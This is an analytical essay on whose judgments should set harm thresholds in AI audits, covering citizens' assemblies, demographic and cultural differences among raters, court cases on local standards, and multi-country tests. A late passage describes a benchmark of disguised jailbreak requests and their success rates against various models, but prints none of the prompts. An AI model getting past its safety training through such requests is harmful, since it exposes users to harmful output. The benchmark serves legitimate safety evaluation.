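AI companies could ask the public where such limits should lie. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' safety policies, gave one developer zero on this criterion for lack of evidence that the company had asked. One way to ask is to hold a *citizens' assembly*, in which randomly selected people hear evidence, discuss it and vote. In the blog post *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) argues that assemblies are well suited to judging values and acceptable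 risk, but not to diagnosing technical incidents. Setting a threshold for harm is a judgment about acceptable risk.

EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an assembly in French-speaking Switzerland that the centre organised with the University of Geneva. The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses. Of the people contacted, 734 answered a questionnaire, and 177 of those volunteered for all four days. The organisers drew 40 of them by lottery, adjusting each person's chance of selection so that the group would resemble the population in age, sex and education and be politically balanced.

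| | Questionnaire respondents | Volunteers | Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 734 | 177 | 40 |
| With a university education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| On the political right (8 to 10 on a scale from 0 to 10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |

The volunteers were more educated and less right-wing than the respondents, and the lottery partly corrected for this. It could not correct for the absence of the nine in ten people who never answered the questionnaire, who may care less about AI or feel less able to discuss it.

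The assembly met over two weekends in November 2025. In the first weekend, members heard from experts and politicians, worked in small groups and identified eight sets of issues. In the second, they reduced these to five and wrote 20 proposals, voting when they had to choose between versions. One proposal was for legislation and an independent audit body to check whether AI meets ethical criteria. The members did not set a numerical threshold for harm, so the assembly shows how to recruit and inform such a group, but not whether the group would produce a usable limit.

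It also shows how much depends on the organisers. The first expert to address the members came from the centre running the event, and by the end the members reported a more favourable view of AI on average. But they rated the centre's neutrality 9.8 out of 11, and learning more about AI may explain the change. A comparison group would help to separate the effects of the process from other causes. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 event with 202 participants from across the United States and a national control group of 273 people.

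Two British citizens' juries came closer to setting a threshold. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports that 18 people in Manchester and 18 in Coventry each spent five days on the subject in 2019. The organisers recruited them through advertisements and matched them to census figures, so they were not a random sample. An independent panel checked the materials for bias.

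The jurors chose between three hypothetical systems. The first was less accurate than human experts but fully explained its decisions, the second matched the experts and partly explained its decisions, and the third was more accurate than the experts but gave no explanations. For diagnosing strokes, 31 of the 36 jurors chose the most accurate system. For a criminal justice decision, only eight chose it, and 15 chose the one with full explanations. Ordinary people can evidently make this kind of trade-off, and their choices depend on what the system is used for. An auditor should therefore ask for separate limits for different uses, such as medical advice and jokes.

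The juries also show the danger of relying on a single group of citizens. Both saw the same materials and presentations, but on AI for recruitment, the Manchester jurors split evenly among the three systems, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose the middle one. A regulator that had held only the Coventry jury would have seen a clear public preference. Holding at least two juries, and treating a limit as provisional when they disagree, would be a sensible precaution.

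## How much the choice of raters changes the verdict

If disabled users, the national public and a few trained assessors would all pass the same AI systems, the choice of reference population would matter little, and an auditor could ask whichever group cost least. The DICES dataset of 2023, which contains judgments of chatbot conversations by people in the United States and India, started a line of research that tests whether different populations judge the output of AI systems in the same way.

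Some studies report clear gaps between men and women, or between Black and White raters, while others find that such traits explain almost none of the variation in people's ratings. Both findings can be true of the same data, because a trait can be nearly useless for predicting one person's rating and still shift the average of a thousand people's.

### A thousand images and 637 raters

*Whose View of Safety?* presents DIVE, a dataset of ratings for 1,000 AI-generated images and the prompts behind them. The researchers recruited 637 people in the United States and Britain, in nearly equal numbers from 30 combinations of gender, generation and ethnicity. Each person rated about 50 images, so each image received about 32 ratings. Raters scored each image twice from 0 to 4, once for how harmful they found it and once for how harmful they thought others would find it.

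| Raters | Average harm to self | Average harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| White | 0.77 | 1.15 |
| Latinx | 0.90 | 1.32 |
| East Asian | 0.91 | 1.24 |
| South Asian | 1.04 | 1.36 |
| Black | 1.20 | 1.35 |

Suppose a set of images fails if its average rating for harm to self reaches 1.0. These images would pass if only men or only White raters judged them, but fail if only women or only Black raters did. Generation made almost no difference, with all three age groups averaging 0.96 or 0.97.

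The wording of the question mattered at least as much as gender. Asking men about others instead of themselves raised their average by 0.39, while the gap between men and women was 0.23. On the question about others, every group in the table would fail the images, and the groups were closer together, with the gap between Black and White raters falling from 0.43 to 0.20.

The groups' scores overlapped heavily. The chance that a woman would score an image as more harmful to herself than a man would was 0.55, where 0.5 means no difference. For Black and White raters it was 0.57. Agreement was low everywhere, at 0.24 after correcting for chance. It was 0.26 among Black raters, 0.23 between them and everyone else, and only 0.33 even among Black members of Generation Z, a cohesive group.

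The researchers favoured images that trained raters had disagreed about, so DIVE probably overstates how much people disagree about ordinary output. But it may understate how much people disagree worldwide, because all the raters lived in two rich English-speaking countries and had to have fluent English and some education after school. The ethnic categories were also crude. For the East Asian group, the researchers recruited people whom Prolific, the recruitment service, listed as either East Asian or Middle Eastern.

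### Whether people react to pictures of their own group

Women and ethnic minorities might have given higher scores because many of the images showed people like them. *Just a strange pic*, the companion study of the same raters and images, tested this explanation by removing those images.

The gap between each person's two scores was smaller for women than for men. That difference barely changed when the researchers removed 350 images that were sexual or about gender, falling from 0.155 points to 0.140. The difference between White raters and everyone else also barely changed, from 0.071 to 0.074, when they removed 200 images about race or nationality.

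So the groups differed in how they judged harm generally, not only in images of themselves. This slightly weakens the case for consulting a group only about outputs that mention it. An auditor who asked women only about sexist images would miss that they also judge other images differently.

But averages can hide the cases where identity matters most. When one prompt contained the n-word, every Black rater called the resulting image safe and every other rater called it unsafe. Black raters were the strictest group on average, so an auditor relying on that average would have wrongly expected them to be the strictest here too.

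*Just a strange pic* recommends asking about harm to self and harm to others separately, and telling raters more clearly whom to consider. It also suggests a separate question about image quality, because some raters took a badly drawn face as a sign of pain. Raters should also be able to explain their answers, since their comments raised emotional and cultural concerns that the fixed categories missed.

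### Chatbot replies and users' requests

For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot replies on gender-related subjects. Each person judged five replies on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, using a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The replies came from a model without safety filtering, so that raters would see many objectionable ones.

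Raters differed in 85.3% of cases, but this figure makes their disagreement look larger than it was, partly because it counts "agree" and "strongly agree" as different answers. Each reply had about three raters, and three people choosing at random from five answers would differ 96% of the time.

Men rated the replies 18% less toxic than women did, while ethnicity, age and politics made no significant difference to toxicity ratings. Black participants rated the replies 44% higher for emotional awareness than White participants did, and conservatives rated them 27% higher than liberals did, but gender made no significant difference. Which groups an auditor needs to balance therefore depends on what the raters are asked to judge.

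In the kind of statistical model the researchers used, such percentages normally describe odds, not points on the scale. If 40% of women called a reply toxic, odds 18% lower for men would mean that about 35% of men did. This five-point gap would matter only in a close case.

In *PluriHarms*, 100 Americans rated the harmfulness of the same 150 user requests, not chatbot answers, from 0 to 100. Features of the requests, such as whether they involved harm to a child, explained 27.3% of the variation in ratings. Raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when the model allowed for combinations of traits. People who had experienced more toxicity online or used social media more gave higher scores, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. Ethnicity was not a significant predictor.

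The requests ranged from harmless to plainly dangerous, so most of the variation was bound to lie between requests. Even so, 2.3% is small, and people's earlier ratings were a better guide. When the researchers showed the language model GPT-4.1 examples of one person's ratings, its predictions of that person's other ratings were off by about 20 points on average, compared with about 25 points when the examples were the group's average ratings. *PluriHarms* presents this as support for adapting AI safety to individuals. An audit can't do that because it has to reach one verdict for many people, but the result shows that people differ consistently in ways that an average hides.

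### The evidence against demographics

Sceptics rightly point out that if one unusually sensitive woman rates 50 comments, a careless analyst may count her as 50 pieces of evidence about women. Researchers avoid this with a *multilevel model*, also known as a mixed-effects model. *Who and What?* (2026) explains that each rater has a personal baseline, stricter or more lenient than average, and each item has one too. The model estimates these baselines along with the effects of traits such as age, so that analysts don't mistake the influence of a few individuals or items for a pattern across a whole group.

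In several studies that use such models, the effect of gender disappears. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) analysed judgments of sexism in tweets and attributed 92% of the variation to the tweets and the other 8% to demographics and unexplained error. Gender and age had no significant effect, although ethnicity did. In *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* (2024), an effect of gender looked significant until the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run. Attitudes were better predictors of the labels, and people who scored higher on a short authoritarianism scale labelled more items as sexist.

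*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) used 13,036 ratings from 262 people of how offensive online comments were. Women's and men's scores differed by 0.02 points, which was not significant. Black raters scored the comments about 0.29 points higher than White raters did, and Hispanic raters about 0.30 points lower. In DIVE, by contrast, White raters gave the lowest scores.

| Study | What people judged | Women and men | Ethnic groups |
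|---|---|---|---|
| *Whose View of Safety?* | Harm from AI images to the rater | Women higher | Differed |
| *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* | Toxicity of chatbot replies | Women higher | No significant difference |
| *PluriHarms* | Harmfulness of requests | Women higher | No significant difference |
| *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* | Offensiveness of comments | No significant difference | Differed |
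| *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* | Sexism in tweets | No significant difference | Differed |
| *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* | Sexism and misogyny | No significant difference | Not tested |

Neither trait mattered every time, and gender mattered least in judgments of sexism, where one might have expected it to matter most. An auditor therefore can't assume that a panel with equal numbers of men and women captures the differences that matter. Still, *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) found that adding raters' demographics improved predictions of their individual ratings by 10%. Adding their survey answers instead gave the same improvement, and adding both gave 22%, so each must contain information the other lacks.

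*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* cites 74% agreement between the majority labels of men and women as a sign of consistency, but the two majorities still differed on about a quarter of the tweets. If only a few men and women labelled each tweet, chance could explain many of those differences. Even so, an auditor who counted sexist tweets might get a different total from each group.

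### How a trait can explain 2% and still change the verdict

Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, fitted a multilevel model to the harm-to-self scores in DIVE. It splits the variation in those scores like this:

| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between images | 0.33 | 19% |
| Differences between topics | 0.05 | 3% |
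| Raters' general strictness | 0.36 | 21% |
| Everything else | 0.97 | 57% |

"Everything else" includes carelessness and one person's particular reaction to one image. When Saakyan and colleagues added age, gender and ethnicity to the model, these traits explained only about 2% of the total variation, yet women scored images 0.25 points higher than men.

The two results are consistent because variance depends on squared distances. When two groups of equal size have averages that differ by *d*, that difference contributes *d*²/4 to the variance. With *d* = 0.25, that is about 0.016 out of a total of 1.71, or 0.9%, so the gap between the groups is small compared with the typical difference between two randomly chosen people.

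An audit doesn't try to predict individual ratings, though. It averages them, and differences between individuals shrink as the panel grows, while a gap between groups doesn't. If *n* raters all score the same large set of images, chance differences in their strictness move the average by about √(0.36/*n*):

| Raters on the panel | Typical error from individual strictness | Gap between an all-male and an all-female panel |
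|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.25 |

When only five raters judge a system, which individuals happen to be chosen affects the verdict about as much as their gender does. If the panel grows to 1,000, individual differences nearly cancel out and the gap between men and women becomes clear.

Some imbalances make little difference. Moving a panel from 50% women to 60% would raise its average by only 0.025. If the fail line is 1.0, a system that averages 0.3 will pass and one that averages 3.0 will fail, whoever the raters are. On this evidence, the make-up of the panel matters mainly when a group is missing or the result is close to the line. Close results may be common, however, because a company that knows the line has little reason to improve its system much beyond it.

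The percentages that the two sides quote also depend on what people rated. In CREHate, a set of texts judged for hate speech, Saakyan and colleagues found about eight times as much variance between texts as between raters. In DIVE, which deliberately uses disputed images, the two were nearly equal. In any dataset that mixes vicious abuse with harmless chat, the items will explain most of the variation. The 92% in the sexism study therefore reflects its tweets as much as its raters, and would probably fall if the researchers kept only the borderline tweets.

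### Putting cultures on a map

Most of these studies compare groups within one or two countries. Saakyan and colleagues found that only eight of 1,062 candidate datasets recorded both where raters came from and their demographics. To compare cultures, they used the Inglehart-Welzel map, which two political scientists based on the World Values Survey, a long-running poll of people's values in many countries.

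One axis of the map runs from traditional values, which emphasise religion, family and deference to authority, to secular ones. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as tolerance of minorities and a say in political decisions. Together they account for more than 70% of the differences between countries' survey answers. Countries that are close on the map and have similar histories form cultural zones, which don't always follow geography. The Philippines, for instance, is in the Latin American zone.

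For each dataset, the researchers first fitted a model with only raters' and items' baselines, plus any extra details the dataset supplied. They then added age, gender and, where available, ethnicity, and finally the cultural zone. If the last step improved the predictions by more than chance would, culture had added information that the demographics did not provide.

In six of the eight datasets, raters' cultural zone helped explain their differences beyond what demographics explained. One of the six was DICES, in which 119 people in the United States and India rated 990 conversations. Across all eight, adding the zone reduced the unexplained differences between raters by an average of 4.6%, about as much as demographics did on their own. Most of the differences were still among people who share a culture. In DIVE, the zone added nothing once the model included demographics, possibly because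 DIVE's raters all lived in the United States or Britain, though they had roots in many countries.

Saakyan and colleagues acknowledge that the map treats each country as one culture and may stigmatise developing countries. They advise recruiting raters by cultural background as well as demographics, and using country of longest residence or birth as a stand-in when nobody has surveyed the raters' values.

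### Outputs that only one group would reject

Saakyan and colleagues also looked for items on which cultures disagreed. They divided the map into four quadrants, such as "traditional and survival", and estimated the probability that most people in each quadrant would call a given item unsafe. An item counted as culturally sensitive if it was more likely than not that exactly one quadrant would reject it. An auditor who left out that quadrant's raters would pass the item.

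In one dataset, a comment attacked the Roman Catholic Church for taking decades to "wise up". None of eight raters from the secular and self-expression quadrant found it harmful, but all five from the traditional and self-expression quadrant did. Another comment praised Uganda for fighting homosexuality. Eleven of 15 raters from the secular and self-expression quadrant called it harmful, compared with one of five from the secular and survival quadrant.

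About 10% of items were culturally sensitive, but the figure depends heavily on how sure the researchers had to be:

| Dataset | More than 50% sure | More than 70% sure | More than 90% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE (AI images) | 13.9% | 5.6% | 0.5% |
| DICES (chatbot conversations) | 13.1% | 7.5% | 1.3% |
| CREHate (hate speech) | 11.1% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| D3 (offensive text) | 10.9% | 3.4% | 0.4% |
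| Severity (harmful topics) | 3.0% | 1.5% | 0.0% |

The method counted any quadrant with at least three raters. If two of three raters called an item unsafe, the method estimated a 69% chance that most of their quadrant would agree. When the other quadrants clearly accepted the item, those two raters were enough for the method to classify it as culturally sensitive at the 50% level, though not at 70%. DIVE gives another reason for caution, because it had the highest share of culturally sensitive items even though cultural zone added nothing there beyond demographics. The 10% is therefore best read as a rough upper estimate for these datasets. The stricter columns underestimate the share, because three raters can hardly ever provide enough evidence to prove a real disagreement.

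Even a few such items can decide an audit. Suppose panels A and B score the same 100 outputs from 0 (harmless) to 4. Both give 90 of them a 0, but A gives the other ten a 1 and B gives them a 3. The averages are 0.1 and 0.3, so the system passes with both panels if the threshold for failing is an average of 1.5. But if no more than 5% of outputs may score 2 or higher, the system passes with A and fails with B, which scores 10% of them that high.

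Disagreements can also cancel out. If A scored five of the ten outputs 3 and the others 1, and B did the reverse, both averages would be 0.2 and both panels would reject five outputs, but not the same five. A company that fixed every output A rejected would fix none of the ones B rejected.

Yu and colleagues found that most published tests count passes and fails, so gaps on particular items matter more for these tests than gaps between averages.

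*Whose View of Safety?* shows how this might work with panels of a realistic size. The researchers repeatedly drew five ratings of each image from one group and five from everyone else, and kept the images that only the first group flagged in at least half the draws. Of the 450 images that touched on bias, the Black, Latinx and South Asian groups each flagged between 24 and 28 that everyone else passed, or 5% to 6%, which is enough to use up a 5% allowance. The share would probably be much lower in ordinary use, because people had written the prompts to provoke harmful images. Yu and colleagues recommend weighting test results by how often each kind of request occurs in real conversations, which would help correct for this.

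### Whether a model can supply the missing raters

Saakyan and colleagues tested whether language models could predict the judgments of an absent group. They trained two models on the quadrants' judgments and prompted two others, GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Flash, to simulate raters from each quadrant. Each model predicted whether most people in a quadrant would call an item unsafe.

On DICES and CREHate, the models beat a baseline that labelled everything unsafe. On D3, the only one of the three datasets with ratings from all four quadrants, they did not beat it consistently. For two of those quadrants, every model did about as well as the baseline or worse. *Whose View of Safety?* had a similar result with a small Gemma model. Giving it the rater's age, gender and ethnicity raised the correlation between its scores and people's from 0.02 to 0.23, which is still weak.

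These models were all small or low-cost, and stronger ones might do better, but an auditor could only find out by comparing their predictions with ratings from the groups concerned. Saakyan and colleagues see more promise in training a model to pick out the items on which cultures are likely to disagree, so that the auditor can send those to people first. Their best model for this scored 0.72 on a measure where flagging every item would score 0.67, so it would save some work but miss many disputes.

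### Which harms divide people most

Bias and stereotypes produced the most disagreement between groups in DIVE. The objections particular to each ethnic group were concentrated there, and Generation Z raters noticed bias that older raters missed. Age made little difference to judgments of violent or sexual images, but South Asian raters flagged several images of both kinds that other people passed.

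Existing safety checks had the same weakness. *Whose View of Safety?* compared the trained raters' majority labels with those of two automated classifiers. The share of images that all three labelled unsafe was 17% for sexual images, 8% for violent ones and only 4% for those that touched on bias. Compared with the diverse raters, all three missed a large share of the biased images. Stereotypes are usually harder to recognise than nudity because recognising them takes some knowledge of the group and its history.

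In *PluriHarms*, people rated requests involving harm to children, self-harm or crime as more harmful than those involving psychological or social harm. They disagreed most about requests with middle to upper-middle scores. One example asked which tools academic papers most often mention in cases of self-harm. Self-harm is among the subjects rated most harmful, but this question could come from a student or from someone in danger.

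Agreement also seems to be higher on general categories than on particular cases. For the Severity dataset, which had the fewest culturally sensitive items, people in eight countries reported how upsetting they found 66 kinds of harmful content. The low figure is only suggestive because the dataset has so few items. Still, people in two countries could easily agree that hate speech is harmful but disagree about whether the comment on Uganda is hate speech.

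## Which country's people count when one system serves many

A company usually trains one chatbot and offers it in dozens of countries. If a user in France asks for a thank-you gift idea and the chatbot suggests chrysanthemums, the recipient may think of death, which the flowers signify there. People in many other countries would see nothing wrong with the suggestion. An auditor who has decided to ask the national public therefore still has to choose which country's public to ask.

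The auditor could ask the public in each country where people use the system, and give each country its own verdict. It could instead apply the strictest public's judgment everywhere, or recruit one international panel and pool its scores. It could also set a minimum standard for all countries and let each one add to it.

Suppose people in three countries score the same outputs for harm from 0 to 4, and the system fails if the average is 1.5 or higher. The large country has 60% of the users and an average score of 0.9. The medium one has 30% of the users and an average of 1.4, and the small one has 10% and an average of 2.4.

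| Answer | Figure compared with 1.5 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Public of each place of use | 0.9, 1.4 and 2.4 | Fails only in the small country |
| Strictest public | 2.4 | Fails everywhere |
| Pooled panel, weighted by users | 1.20 | Passes everywhere |
| Pooled panel, countries weighted equally | 1.57 | Fails everywhere |
| Shared minimum with local additions | 0.9, 1.4 and 2.4, after a check against the minimum | Fails everywhere if the outputs breach the minimum, otherwise only in the small country |

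Courts have already had to choose between answers like these, in disputes over toilet paper, face cream, pornography and a video of a stabbing.

### Cotton in Italy but not in France

The European Court of Justice's *F.lli Graffione SNC v Ditta Fransa* (1996) arose from the sale of toilet paper and disposable handkerchiefs under the name "Cotonelle". Judges in Milan ordered the manufacturer, Scott, to stop using the name because Italian shoppers might think the products contained cotton. Competitors brought similar cases in France and Spain, but the name stayed in use there. An Italian supermarket then sold Cotonelle products imported from France, and a wholesaler that could no longer get them from Scott sued the supermarket.

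The Court held that one member state may ban a name that is lawful in another, because linguistic, cultural and social differences can make the name mislead shoppers in one state but not the other. But the ban must be necessary and proportionate, and the risk of deception must be serious enough to outweigh the free movement of goods. If a milder measure would protect shoppers, the state must use it instead.

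Four years later, in *Estée Lauder Cosmetics v Lancaster Group* (2000), the European Court of Justice considered a dispute over the word "lifting" in the name of a firming cream. Estée Lauder had argued in a Cologne court that the word misled German buyers about the cream's effects. Lancaster, which sold the cream, replied that nobody had objected in other member states and that it shouldn't have to repackage the product for Germany alone. The European Court told the German judges to apply the average-consumer test and to consider whether social, cultural or linguistic factors gave "lifting" a different meaning in Germany. It doubted that a reasonably circumspect buyer would expect lasting effects, but left the decision to the German judges.

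Under EU law, the test for deception is based on consumers where the product is sold, but they aren't presumed to differ from consumers elsewhere. An auditor could check for a difference by showing the same chatbot reply to people in Germany and France. If 30% of Germans and 8% of French people misunderstood it, the company could add an explanation for German users. That would cost far less than repackaging a cream, so an objection like Lancaster's is weaker for a chatbot.

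The case for using raters from each country is that they receive the outputs and know what the words mean there. The main practical objection is cost. A company active in 150 countries would need 75,000 raters for panels of 500, and might need them again for each new model. A country can also contain several publics. In the United Arab Emirates, where most residents are foreign nationals, a panel of Emiratis would leave out most of the people whom a chatbot might offend or mislead.

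### The most puritan community in America

American law on sexual material provides the clearest case against letting the strictest public set the standard for everyone. Under *Miller*, the obscenity case, jurors may apply the standards of their own community, which is manageable when a publisher chooses where to send its magazines. In 1998, Congress used a similar test in the Child Online Protection Act, which restricted commercial web material that was "harmful to minors". A federal appeals court blocked the law, reasoning that web publishers couldn't control where people read their pages, so they would have to put age checks on anything that might offend "the most puritan of communities in any state".

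In *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2002), eight of the nine US Supreme Court justices held that this reasoning wasn't enough by itself to invalidate the law, though they disagreed on most other points.

| Justices | View of local standards on the internet |
|---|---|
| Thomas, Rehnquist and Scalia | Publishers must meet the standards of every community they reach, or use a medium that lets them choose |
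| O'Connor and Breyer, writing separately | Courts should use a national standard |
| Kennedy, Souter and Ginsburg | Local variation is a real burden on speech, and a national standard would still vary in practice |
| Stevens, dissenting | The variation makes the law unconstitutional, even with a national standard |

Kennedy imagined a publisher in an avant-garde town who wants to speak only to his neighbours. Anyone in a traditional rural community who reads the page becomes "the arbiter of propriety on the Web". Breyer thought local standards would give the most puritan community a "heckler's Internet veto" over the rest of the country.

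The problem is worse between countries because publics are strict about different things. Suppose the public in each of 40 countries objects to 1% of a chatbot's answers, with no overlap. Applying the strictest judgment to each answer would remove 40% of them, although no public objected to more than 1%. Sometimes no answer could satisfy everyone. If two countries claim the same province, people in each may reject a map that gives it to the other, and people in both may reject one that marks it as disputed.

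Still, following the strictest public's judgment can be sensible when the remedy is only a small burden on other users, as a label is. The EU's deepfake rule works roughly this way, since a video may need a label if it would deceive any part of its foreseeable audience. Removing an answer is a larger burden because it keeps the answer from everyone who wanted it.

Technology has also changed since 2002. A company that runs a chatbot through its own app can usually tell which country a user is in, so it doesn't have to give everyone the version that suits the strictest country. Developers of *open-weight models*, which anyone can download and run, still face the old difficulty because they can't adjust their models country by country after release, though a business that builds a service on such a model can adjust that service.

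### From local standards to a pooled one

Justice O'Connor (2002) defended a national standard in her separate opinion in *Ashcroft*. The jury in *Miller* had applied the standards of California, a state of more than 33 million people that includes both liberal Berkeley and conservative Bakersfield. She argued that if jurors could generalise about California, they could generalise about the whole country.

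The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, adopted this approach in *United States v. Kilbride* (2009). Two men had sent bulk emails advertising pornographic websites, and a jury in Arizona had convicted them of obscenity, among other crimes. The judges combined the opinions in *Ashcroft* and concluded that a national standard must apply to obscenity on the internet, including email, because senders can't control where people open their messages. They upheld the convictions anyway because the law had been too unsettled for the trial judge's error to be obvious. Not all other federal appeals courts have followed the ruling.

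The trial evidence was a poor basis for a national standard. Prosecutors called eight witnesses from around the country, all of whom had complained about the emails, and cited more than 662,000 complaints to the Federal Trade Commission. The complaints showed that the emails had upset many Americans, but not what the average American would accept. The Ninth Circuit also conceded that jurors might interpret a national standard according to their own community's views, and it left room for later defendants to prove that the results still varied too much. *Obscenity on the Internet*, Kagan's law review note on the decision, discusses the need for empirical research into what national standards are.

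An auditor with a properly sampled panel avoids some of this trouble, because raters can give their own views and leave the auditor to combine them. A pooled international panel also suits a product that is the same everywhere, and a small country's most sensitive citizens can't dictate its single verdict.

However, pooling requires weights, and O'Connor's argument becomes less convincing as the countries differ more in size and culture. Suppose an auditor pooled ten countries by population: India, Indonesia, Japan, South Korea, Türkiye, the UAE, the United States, Germany, France and Spain. Indians would make up more than half the panel. If each country had equal weight instead, one Emirati would count for more than a hundred Indians.

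Under either choice, the audit would miss the French reader's problem with the chrysanthemums. If every French rater objected and nobody else did, the objection rate would be 10% on a panel that weighted those ten countries equally. A pooled panel is better suited to harms that people recognise everywhere, such as scams, than to harms that only people with local knowledge would notice.

### Eleven seconds of video

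On 15 April 2024, an attacker stabbed a bishop during a service in a Sydney suburb. An 11-second clip spread on social media, and the next day Australia's eSafety Commissioner ordered X to remove 65 posts containing it. The order relied on the standards that reasonable adults generally accept, which Australia also uses to classify films. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin notes that the clip showed no blood or visible weapon, and doubts that it was as extreme as other material that officials have banned.

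X blocked the posts for users with Australian internet addresses, but people in Australia could still see them through a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location. The Commissioner therefore asked a court to make X hide the posts worldwide.

In *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* (2024), Justice Kennett of the Federal Court of Australia refused to extend a temporary injunction requiring X to keep certain posts from users worldwide. The law required X to take "all reasonable steps" to keep the posts from anyone physically in Australia, including VPN users. He accepted that only worldwide removal would do this completely, but held that it went beyond what the law could reasonably require. If the law did require it, an Australian official would decide what people everywhere could see on social media, which each country's government would ordinarily decide for itself.

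This was an interim ruling, and the Commissioner dropped the case in June 2024. Kennett had also called the standards of reasonable adults "highly debatable". But even if a perfect survey had found that every Australian wanted the clip gone, it would have given no evidence of what people in Brazil or Kenya thought. Choosing a national public therefore limits both who gives the verdict and where it should apply.

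Kennett added that X could easily have justified choosing to remove the posts worldwide, as other platforms had done. A company may adopt the strictest public's standard as its own policy, but that does not give that country's regulator the right to impose it on everyone.

Which countries a verdict against an AI company affects depends on the remedy. A filter that applies only to Australian users works much like X's block, and users can likewise get around it with a VPN. If a regulator makes the company retrain its only model, the change affects users in every country. An auditor who relies on one country's public to identify a problem should therefore recommend a local fix where one would work.

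### A shared list and a local one

A shared minimum with local additions resembles the approach in *Graffione*, where the Court applied a common test but accepted different results for good reasons. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, May 2026) uses a similar structure to test language models in the ten countries listed above. The benchmark has two parts.

The first contains 450 *jailbreak* prompts per country, which are harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safety training. They cover five categories, such as crime and discrimination. Each category has five kinds of harm common to every country and five specific to one country. One South Korean example is fraud involving *jeonse*, a system in which tenants pay a large lump-sum deposit.

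To find the local harms, Choi and colleagues had one language model search the web for ten candidates in each category and another check them. Two native speakers from the country then rated the surviving candidates, and the researchers kept the five with the best average rank. Models also drafted the harmful requests, native speakers selected three for each kind of harm, and an automated process disguised them. The native speakers could reject a bad suggestion, but a harm the first model never proposed could not make the list.

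The second part has 100 everyday requests per country, each containing a detail that would cause offence or break the law there. In one request for Türkiye, the user's plans include throwing away bread, which people there consider disrespectful. The model passes if it detects the problem.

| Average for ten leading models | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Local problems noticed |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 34.5% | 69.5% |
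| Indonesia | 38.7% | 52.9% |
| Türkiye | 39.1% | 38.5% |
| India | 42.2% | 37.7% |
| France | 43.6% | 46.1% |
| Germany | 43.9% | 51.6% |
| Japan | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Spain | 48.3% | 47.2% |
| South Korea | 52.8% | 59.8% |
| United Arab Emirates | 57.0% | 44.1% |

The models were best at both noticing local problems and resisting jailbreaks in the United States. South Korea came second for noticing local problems but second to last for resisting jailbreaks, so a single score per country would mislead. Results differed more between models than between countries. Jailbreaks succeeded 2.8% of the time against Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 98.8% of the time against Mistral Large 3.

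The models recognised the problem 83.2% of the time when users asked about the sensitive detail directly, but 49.9% of the time when it appeared within a longer request. An audit that tests a chatbot by asking it directly about customs would therefore overestimate how well it protects users who don't know to ask.

The researchers also tested 27 models built for particular countries, and most detected fewer than 15% of the local problems. Some resisted jailbreaks only because their replies were irrelevant or incoherent. Audits evidently still need local raters when a system's developer is local.

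The country figures need some caution. Each country had its own prompts, so the Emirati jailbreaks may have been better. Each country also had only one language, and the models noticed more when prompted in English than in the non-European languages. Part of India's low score may therefore reflect how well the models handle Hindi more than what they know about India.

### One annotator per country

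Two native speakers per country chose the test items. Ten of the 20 were co-authors of the study and ten were freelancers. All had lived in the country for at least 15 years and had a degree and relevant expertise. They agreed almost completely on simple checks, such as whether a request sounded natural, but only moderately on how offensive a breach of custom would be (a weighted kappa of 0.50).

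A model judge, GPT-5.2, then scored the responses. To check its scores, one annotator in each of seven countries labelled 100 jailbreak responses and 50 cultural ones. The judge's labels matched theirs on 82.9% of the jailbreak responses (kappa 0.66) and 87.6% of the cultural ones (kappa 0.75). No human annotator checked the judge's scores for France, Indonesia or Türkiye.

That is reasonable evidence that the judge could apply the researchers' instructions in several languages. It can't show how the countries' publics differ, because each country had only one annotator, and a difference between Japan and Spain could just be a difference between those two people. Even if two countries had identical publics, the average scores from one rater in each would typically differ by √(2 × 0.36) ≈ 0.85 points on the five-point scale, assuming people varied in strictness as much as the DIVE image raters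 did (a variance of 0.36). That is more than three times DIVE's gap between men and women.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their highly educated annotators may not represent every perspective within a culture. An auditor could use their list of local harms, since compiling it depends mainly on knowledge, and recruit a larger panel to judge how serious each harm is.

### Experts from nine countries

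Public bodies have run multi-country tests too. In November 2024, Singapore's media and technology authority, IMDA, brought together 54 experts from China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam. According to IMDA's *Red Teaming Challenge* (2025), the experts searched language models for harmful stereotypes. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* says that more than 300 people from seven countries also took part online, and that participants tested four models in English and regional languages.

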